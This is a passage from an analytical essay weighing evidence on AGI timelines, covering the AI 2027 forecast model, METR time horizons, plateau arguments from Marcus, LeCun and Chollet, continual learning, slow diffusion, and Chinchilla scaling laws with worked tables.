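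The forecasters' final dates, which they set after weighing everything else, still depend heavily on judgement. In August Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Eli Lifland, using the same model, had a median of January 2030 and didn't reach 90% until October 2070. The group found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. But these measures only set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. All three estimates share the rest of the model, so any mistake there would affect every date.

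By November the fourth premise had become less important to the group's forecast. Lifland and colleagues linearly extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Even with no further acceleration from automation, they projected a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Like most of the group's November forecasts, this one depends on METR's report.

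### The curve that bends upwards

The model behind *AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a curve on which doublings get faster, with each one taking 10% less time than the one before. This small change has a very large effect. If the next doubling takes *d* months, the time for all the doublings that follow, however many there are, is

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10*d* months. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, that is 36 months. The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and shows when an automated coder would arrive if it needed a horizon of one working year, ten years or more.

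| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| 10 working years | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | May 2030 | November 2028 |
| No finite length is enough | Never | September 2029 |

The curve hardly matters if the required horizon is one year, but it determines the answer for longer horizons, so the uncertainty about the required horizon is important.

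In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in a long critique that *AI 2027* had assumed this curve rather than finding it in the data. Titotal also objected that the curve makes present ability almost irrelevant, since reaching an infinite horizon takes ten times as long as the next doubling, whether models can now handle tasks of a minute or a month. The *AI 2027* team accepted that other parts of the model contained errors but defended the curve in principle. They argued that an AI that equals people at everything would match them at any task length, so its horizon would be effectively infinite even though its ability was finite. Horizons must therefore at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. They also thought that going from one month to two probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two.

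That seems a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% per doubling or thinking that the bend has already begun. In the early data, which covered models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Later results were less clear. The *AI 2027* curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 scored 25 minutes that August. A commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, but the horizon passed three hours in April 2026, a sevenfold rise in eight months. The curve was too fast, but only by months. Steady doublings about every three months would also explain that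 rise, so it doesn't show that the doublings are speeding up.

### Why a long horizon should amount to AGI

METR gives several reasons why a model with a 50% horizon of one working year in 2028 wouldn't necessarily be able to do everybody's job. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced employees. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter but grows equally fast, that field is about ten doublings behind, which is about three years at the 3.6-month rate and nearly six at the seven-month rate.

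METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a program can score them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involve dealing with other agents and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. METR's results partly support him. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so the time a person needs leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine.

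It is also unclear what a year-long task is. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Few people spend a year on one such task; most do thousands of shorter ones and get better at the job as they go. A year-long horizon is therefore longer than most jobs require, but it doesn't measure the learning over weeks that Shane Legg says current systems lack.

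The best answer to these objections is that AI only needs to be good at AI research in 2028, not at every job. That research consists largely of software and machine-learning work, where horizons are longest. Automated researchers could then develop whatever is missing, including a way for models to learn on the job. The case for AGI therefore depends on the fourth premise, even if the group's forecast of a superhuman researcher does not.

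The evidence on whether AI has the judgement for research is mixed. In TasteVal, a test that Clark cites, AI systems worked on eight tasks from real AI development. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. AI did worse in METR's November tests, which asked models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The results are compatible because TasteVal measures how well a system designs experiments and reads the results once somebody has chosen the problem, whereas METR's test left more of that choice to the model. For now, people can supply the missing judgement. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told METR its speed-up came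 mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. For AGI to arrive by 2028, either models must soon learn to choose good problems, or human researchers with very fast AI assistants must find what is missing in about two years.

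## The case that AI progress is plateauing

The forecasts for 2028 depend on AI continuing to improve at about its recent rate, but critics were predicting a slowdown long before ChatGPT. Several of those predictions failed, though the argument behind them can be made more strongly than most critics made it. Language models improved mainly because developers trained larger networks on more text. Good new text is now scarce and each larger run costs far more than the last, so developers get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and test-time compute instead. These methods work best on verifiable tasks. AI will therefore keep improving at mathematics and coding, but level off well short of AGI at work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

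A run of impressive proofs would refute some of the simpler claims that critics have made since 2012, but not this argument, which predicts such proofs.

### Plateau claims from 2012 to 2026

Gary Marcus has been predicting a plateau for longer than almost anyone. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. His best-known version of the argument, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), opens with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method. Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still employed radiologists in 2022.

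Marcus's 2022 essay made two claims. The first was that developers were perhaps already close to diminishing returns from building ever larger systems. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a significant advance, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Marcus's blog. The second claim was that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. When Communications of the ACM later interviewed Marcus about diminishing returns, he described the essay as being about this second claim. That description is fair but incomplete, and no result so far could have disproved the claim about AGI.

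In late 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion model, intended as a big jump in ability, had fallen short of internal expectations, and The Information reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic (News Anyway, *Are We Approaching Peak AI*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year to start his own company, offered the explanation that pretraining depends on text from the internet, and "there is only one internet" (2ooks, *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*).

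Sutskever thought the age of scaling had given way to an age of research, in which progress would come from new algorithms, synthetic data and models that learn while people use them. OpenAI had already released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The models people used could therefore keep improving even if pretraining produced smaller gains than expected.

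In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up present methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this as proof of a plateau, and some overstate it. cdrift, for example, reports that 76% of researchers believe scaling alone *will not* deliver AGI. The actual finding concerns only one route to AGI and has no date attached. The survey is good evidence that most respondents thought AGI would need something new, but it doesn't help estimate how long that will take to find.

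GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators after its release in August 2025. Hopes had built up in the more than two years since GPT-4, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, so people had already seen much of the improvement. The consultant Christopher Penn described GPT-5 as a router that passes each question to one of several specialised models, and News Anyway treats this design as a tacit admission that scaling had reached its practical limits. That seems weak evidence, since a router also saves money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. Eight months after GPT-5's release, the best 80% time horizon of any model was about seven times GPT-5's.

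In 2026, two reports from Stanford appeared to contradict each other. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics published that spring, AI's abilities were outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure them. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarised the findings as "AI isn't plateauing. Instead, it's accelerating." On 10 November, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, released its third. The headline of Constantin's (2026) article, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, suggests the opposite conclusion.

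AI100's own wording is milder. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces AI100's 12 main findings. In the first, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI over the last five years to scaling, but adds that the scaling paradigm "is running into data and compute constraints", which is "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute" (also called test-time compute). The panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, therefore expects developers to change methods. Its final finding is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. If that pace lasts, the panel writes, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". A panel that believed AI had plateaued would be unlikely to write that.

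Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, made a related argument in her 2026 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". One of her examples, News Anyway reports, is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model from 2023 with about 22 times as many parameters. The comparison shows that size alone is a poor guide to ability. It also shows that progress continued by other means, since the smaller model did better partly because Meta trained it on much more text.

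### What LeCun, Chollet and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun has called models built on word prediction alone a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as the blogger Ephektikoi (2026) notes. He proposes a system that learns a "world model", which would let it predict the result of an action before taking it. A toddler learns what happens to a tipped cup by tipping a few over, whereas a language model learns about spills mostly from written descriptions. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and then to plan by searching for actions whose predicted results meet a goal. He accepts that language models are useful, and he has said that human-level AI could be several years to a decade away.

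Developers reply that their models no longer learn only from text. The models also train on images, and in RL they get feedback that no book can provide, such as a program crashing. Ephektikoi anticipates this reply and answers that if a system no longer relies on what people have written, it has become a different technology from current chatbots. But this makes the disagreement largely about what "present methods" means. If it means word prediction alone, LeCun may well be right, but the laboratories had moved beyond that by the end of 2024. If it also covers RL, tools and whatever developers add next year, the claim of a ceiling is much bolder and has much less evidence.

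François Chollet thinks AI systems lack the ability to handle novelty. In 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a test called ARC to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different every time, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much. Early language models did very badly, which Chollet took as a sign that they mostly retrieved patterns they had already seen.

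Chollet partly changed his mind in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC test, or 87.5% with far more computing power. He called this a real advance in adapting to new tasks but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. Models' scores on later, harder versions of ARC have also risen.

Mathematics offers a more striking example of novelty. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and that others have independently verified it. The problem had been open since 1859, so there was no existing proof to copy. This seriously challenges the claim that language models only recombine what they have read. It is less of a challenge to Chollet, whose definition concerns how much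 experience a system needs to learn something new. A machine that proves a major theorem after training on most of the world's mathematics could still learn far less efficiently than a student.

Marcus thinks language models lack reliability and the explicit rules that would provide it. In the Communications of the ACM interview, he compares language models to the fast, reflexive half of the human mind, and classical AI, which follows explicit rules, to the slower, deliberate half. He wants to combine the two, but he thinks machines would also have to observe something and build a structured representation of how it works, which is close to what LeCun wants.

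Marcus now says that companies have quietly taken his advice. In an interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he argued that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with ordinary code while letting the public believe that they simply build bigger models. This code, called a harness, selects the information the model receives and carries out the actions it requests. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness for its coding assistant, which had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around the simple loop that turns a model into an agent.

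That figure shows that harnesses are large, but the number of lines of code doesn't measure how much of the ability comes from the model. A better test would be to put an old model in a new harness and see how much worse it does than a new one. Marcus's reading also makes his claim of a "wall" harder to test. If he counts every success of a model with a harness as a success for hybrid AI, deep learning could have hit a wall even if AI progresses as fast as the most optimistic forecasters expect.

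He has better evidence on reliability. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), the index found that a top model excelled at competition mathematics but read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Agents still failed about one task in three, and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) calls the gap between capability and reliability the year's defining problem for IT managers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways.

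In November, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, acknowledged an argument that things are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. His doubt is about returns on investment rather than ability.

### Whether errors must compound

LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to expect a ceiling, in talks from 2023 onwards. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, that steps fail independently, and that a single mistake ruins the whole answer. A run of *n* steps then succeeds only if every step does, so

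*P*(success) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Setting this to one half gives the length of run that has even odds of success:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*

| Chance of error at each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length of run with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically never | About 14 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | About 693 steps |
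| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | About 6,900 steps |

Under these assumptions, a worker who gets 99% of steps right would fail most 100-step jobs. Infobae's columnist, who builds AI agents for companies, saw something similar, writing that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a row would lose its way. If that means it failed half the time, its error rate was nearly 7% per step.

The algebra is correct, but the argument's weakest assumption is that one mistake ruins everything. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *r*). Repairing nine mistakes in ten cuts a 1% rate to 0.1%, which lengthens the 50% run in the table from about 69 steps to about 693. LeCun's own formula therefore implies that modest gains in reliability greatly lengthen the work a model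 can finish, because each halving of the error rate doubles the run. If each step represents a fixed amount of human work, halving the error rate every 3.6 months would double the time horizon every 3.6 months.

The Riemann proof is an extreme example of error correction. The original version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. Even at one mistake per million lines, the chance of writing the original without an error would be about three in a hundred million, so the work was possible only because something caught the mistakes.

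METR's data also count against the assumption that steps fail independently. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, as the formula assumes, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The early Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which would imply a 50% horizon of under ten hours, but METR's estimate was at least 16. Models therefore fail at long tasks less often than the formula predicts from their results on short ones. This is probably partly because a model's success depends heavily on the particular task, as GPT-5's results showed. The finding only partly supports the optimists, because extra attempts don't help much with a task that a model fails every time.

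A more careful version of the argument is that the error rate can fall but will never reach zero. Ephektikoi cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can eliminate false statements, and argues that error rates would fall steadily even if they were approaching a floor. If the lowest possible error rate per step is *f*, no model can complete more than about 0.69/*f* steps with a 50% chance of making no errors. But human professionals make mistakes too, so the floor rules out AGI only if it is higher than their error rate, and the proof doesn't establish how high it is. The blogger argues more convincingly that checking a model's work with tools helps only if the check tests the claim that matters. Lean does this for a mathematical proof, but no similar tool exists for a business plan or a diagnosis.

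### What each claim predicted for 2025 and 2026

The different versions of the plateau claim made different predictions, and some made none that two years could test.

| Claim | What it implied for 2025–26 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs have stopped paying (late-2024 reports, Sutskever) | Developers turn to other methods, and base models barely improve | Developers did turn to RL and test-time compute, but OpenAI says its base models kept improving |
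| AI progress as a whole is slowing (reaction to GPT-5) | Smaller gains and slower growth in time horizons | Time horizons grew faster than their average since 2019 |
| Errors compound (LeCun) | Agents keep failing at long tasks | Wrong for software, where agents now finish some tasks that take a person a week |
| Models can't handle novelty (Chollet) | Failure on problems unlike the training data | Wrong in mathematics, though models may still learn inefficiently |
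| Models are unreliable (Marcus) | Elementary mistakes alongside brilliant results | Right, at least into spring 2026 |
| Scaling present methods won't produce AGI (AAAI survey) | Nothing specific | Untested, since developers changed their methods |
| AI investment won't pay (Marcus) | Little profit | Right so far, according to both Marcus and the AI100 panel |

The evidence on pretraining comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Mowshowitz writes that perplexity has improved over time. That rules out a complete stop in pretraining progress, but the gains could be getting more expensive, and OpenAI chose what to publish.

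In Constantin's account, the AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". Technology shares then fell sharply in November. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) took this as a sign that the bubble had burst and noted that Oracle's shares had lost about 61% since he called the peak in September 2025. The Riemann proof appeared within days of that post, so the fall in share prices coincided with a major advance in capability. A lasting fall in investment could still slow AI later by leaving laboratories with less money for chips.

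The stronger argument, that AI will keep improving at verifiable tasks and level off elsewhere, has held up better than most of the claims in the table. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR fits it well, but their success at judging experiments in TasteVal fits less well. The argument doesn't explain models' trouble reading clocks, which must have some other cause, since anyone can check what time a clock shows and a developer could generate millions of training examples.

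## The case for continued progress and a later AGI

Many people who reject dates near 2028 expect AI to keep improving quickly. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve its own software fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil thinks this is probably their biggest disagreement.

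The philosopher Dan Williams calls his version of this view "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that the result will quickly surpass people at virtually every cognitive task, and that the world will then change within years rather than decades. He accepts the direction of all three claims but disputes their speed and scale. He points out that changes this large and fast almost never happen, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. This is a better reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the world than to doubt AGI itself, which could arrive without one. Williams also concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument.

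In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam similarly expects extremely rapid progress but calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The more specific reasons for a later date are that present systems lack some abilities a worker needs, that the last part of a job is the hardest to automate, and that physical work and institutions change slowly.

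### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that a missing ability will delay AGI. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) in June, he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked, whereas a model lost whatever it had picked up when each session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

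This ability is called continual learning, and the obstacle to it is "catastrophic forgetting". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training it on something new overwrites what was there. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. The human brain avoids it by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly. The store of recent experience that Shane Legg proposes would play the part of the hippocampus.

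In the meantime developers use substitutes, most commonly notes. An agent saves text files about its work, and software adds the relevant ones to the model's context next time. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, describes all current continual learning as working this way, and often badly. Claude's memory system, for instance, tends to bring irrelevant facts about the user into its answers. Notes also lose whatever is hard to put into words. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

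A model can also keep the experience itself in its context, the text it can take into account at once. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context might hold all six months. Patel rejects this approach in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* because the record would grow with every user and every month, whereas people compress what they learn into general lessons. Lessons kept in the context also don't change the model's parameters, so the model itself doesn't improve.

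The most direct substitute is frequent retraining. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel in 2025 that people learn a job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers both differences of degree that are shrinking. He thought simple retraining would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that developers just hadn't made it easy to use.

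That may be true of transcripts, but Patel has since given a good reason why it won't extend to every job. RL works best when a developer can run the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to fix an identical copy of a program, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as much from each training example as a person does. Jobs where examples are scarce and results take months provide little data for retraining.

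Anthropic's researchers were more hopeful. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a month of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel says of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Laboratories may have something better in private.

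Demis Hassabis thinks much the same gaps must be closed before AGI arrives, according to Tom's Guide, yet he still expects it in 2028 or 2029. A list of missing abilities doesn't imply a date without an estimate of how long each will take to build. In 2025, Patel estimated even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the receipts, by 2028. He gave the same odds for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He saw no obvious way to build this second kind of AI, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

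One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that they agreed about nearly everything except continual learning, which he expected by the end of 2028 because automated research would lead to its discovery sooner.

Patel has now largely accepted this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Recent results in mathematics changed his mind. AI had solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions, and he thinks AI research needs deep questions less than mathematics does, because the main question in a laboratory is whether a new method works.

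He still thinks the ability is missing, but he no longer thinks the search for it will be limited to the pace of human researchers. His new date therefore depends on automated research, and anyone who doubts that has little reason to abandon his earlier estimate. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) had already offered some indirect evidence for a later date. It argued that laboratories have little reason to pay companies to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel, as they were doing, if a machine that learns like a person is close. This evidence is weak because a laboratory that expected such a machine in three years would still need products to sell in the meantime.

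The need for continual learning delays AGI, at least by any definition that includes learning a new job. It may also make AGI's arrival more abrupt. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what each had learned, so a system that learned on the job could soon know thousands of jobs. Greenblatt cautions that this would take longer if such learning used a lot of computing power.

### The last part of a job

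Andrej Karpathy worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, and that work shaped his view of how long AGI would take. The Dwarkesh Podcast published his October 2025 interview with the line "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". In it he described a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, takes about the same amount of work. The first nine is enough for an impressive demonstration. Karpathy recalled a faultless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014, but Waymo, which grew out of that project, didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

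The last part takes so long because what remains is rare. A car meets ordinary traffic every minute, but it might drive for months before a police officer waves it through a red light. If each nine takes *k* years, the wait is

*T* = *k* × log₁₀(*e*₀ / *e*₁)

where *e*₀ is the present error rate and *e*₁ the rate the job requires. At two years per nine, a system that gets one task in ten wrong needs eight years to reach one in 100,000.

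*k* need not be two years, though. Each added nine requires a tenfold cut in errors, or about 3.3 halvings. If error rates halved every 3.6 months, the recent doubling time for METR's time horizons, each nine would take only about a year. Most jobs also need fewer nines than driving does. For example, a programmer can test an agent's work and discard it if it fails, while a car crash can't be undone.

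Karpathy's experience over the following months supports the faster rate for programming. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that his "decade" was mainly an estimate of how long agents would take to work properly. Two months later, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left 20% to agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. He now has a stake in the outcome, because he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

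None of these remarks included a new date for AGI, and parts of his old argument remain. He advised anyone whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they build on wrong assumptions without checking them. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), he says they still need human direction, judgement and taste. Agents have taken over much of the typing in one occupation, programming, but people still do the part that is hardest to specify. In October 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, while a "small sliver" were watching "the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

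Whether that part delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Legg's minimal AGI must have no gaps, so it can't arrive until AI can do the hardest tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute requires superior performance on only 90% of the tasks in each occupation. A system could meet that standard while still unable to do the hardest tenth of every job, and the delay would then be in its economic effects.

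### Factories, laboratories and habits

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI's effects will come slowly. They call AI "normal" because they think it will have to pass through the same stages as electricity and the internet, not because they think it is minor; they also compare it to the industrial revolution. Better models come first, then products built on them, then early adoption, and finally adaptation, in which organisations rearrange their work around the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun even in software.

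His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains took 40 years to arrive. They came when owners put power wherever it was needed and laid out the factory around the assembly line, which also meant new training, hiring practices and labour laws.

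This argument doesn't require AI to plateau. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

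The economist Noah Smith replies that adoption can be quick once a technology is useful enough. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he cites research on electrification and computerised machines in which productivity rose rapidly wherever the technology crossed that threshold. Both accounts could be true of factories if the right design took a long time to arrive but each plant changed quickly after adopting it. It is unclear how long the equivalent wait will be for AI, but an AGI could shorten it by helping owners redesign their factories, which a motor couldn't do.

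Patel wrote in 2025 that big companies haven't transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. The listing for his later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), includes a section called "Economic diffusion lag is cope". If he is right, slow adoption is partly evidence of missing abilities, and adoption should speed up when models acquire them. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim of slow diffusion, along with the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

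Physical work is a separate difficulty. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* uses the atomic bomb as an example. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that scientists alone could not have produced the bomb. But the project took about three years, so physical work on that scale needn't take decades when a government will pay for it.

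Experiments on living things are harder to hurry. Suppose a project needs *R* years of thinking and *W* years of waiting for results. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the project takes

*T* = *W* + *R* / *s*

If a drug needs four years of thinking and six of trials, AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 6.4, and even infinitely fast thinking leaves six. Better choices help more than further speed if they make half the trial time unnecessary, which would cut the project to 3.4 years.

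Slow trials and factories delay cures and economic growth, but they don't obviously delay AGI if it is defined only by cognitive work. Real-world delays would slow AGI itself if some cognitive skills can be learned only through real experience. Nobody can simulate enough elections or start-ups to train a model as a politician or founder, so it might have to take part in real ones and wait months for each result. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the optimists' answer that automated researchers would first invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, and would then need only a little real experience to check it.

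Under the most demanding definitions, such as AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, AI must also do physical work, so slow progress in robotics delays the milestone itself. Erdil's 2040 date is also for full automation, which partly explains why it is later than 2028. The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because he gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

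## Whether more computing power, data and money will keep paying off

All the forecasts so far, early or late, depend on how much another tenfold increase in computing power will improve AI and how long companies can keep paying for such increases. Scaling laws predict exactly how much a model's error on text will fall, but nobody has a formula for translating that error into ability.

### What ten times the computing power buys

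The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from too little data. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. (The simpler formula in the first section used *E* for the loss that training can remove, which here is the sum of the other two terms.)

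DeepMind's original constants were wrong because its fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the training runs from a published chart, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The corrected constants imply that developers should train models on about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did with its own model, Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's method in other ways and found its guidance robust.

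Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the computing power can train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The table starts from Chinchilla and applies this tenfold increase twice.

| Operations in training | Parameters | Tokens | Removable loss | Total loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
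| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |

The second tenfold increase uses ten times as much extra computing power as the first and produces two-thirds as much improvement, so each extra unit produces about a fifteenth as much. Returns diminish steeply but never reach zero, because each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that can still be removed.

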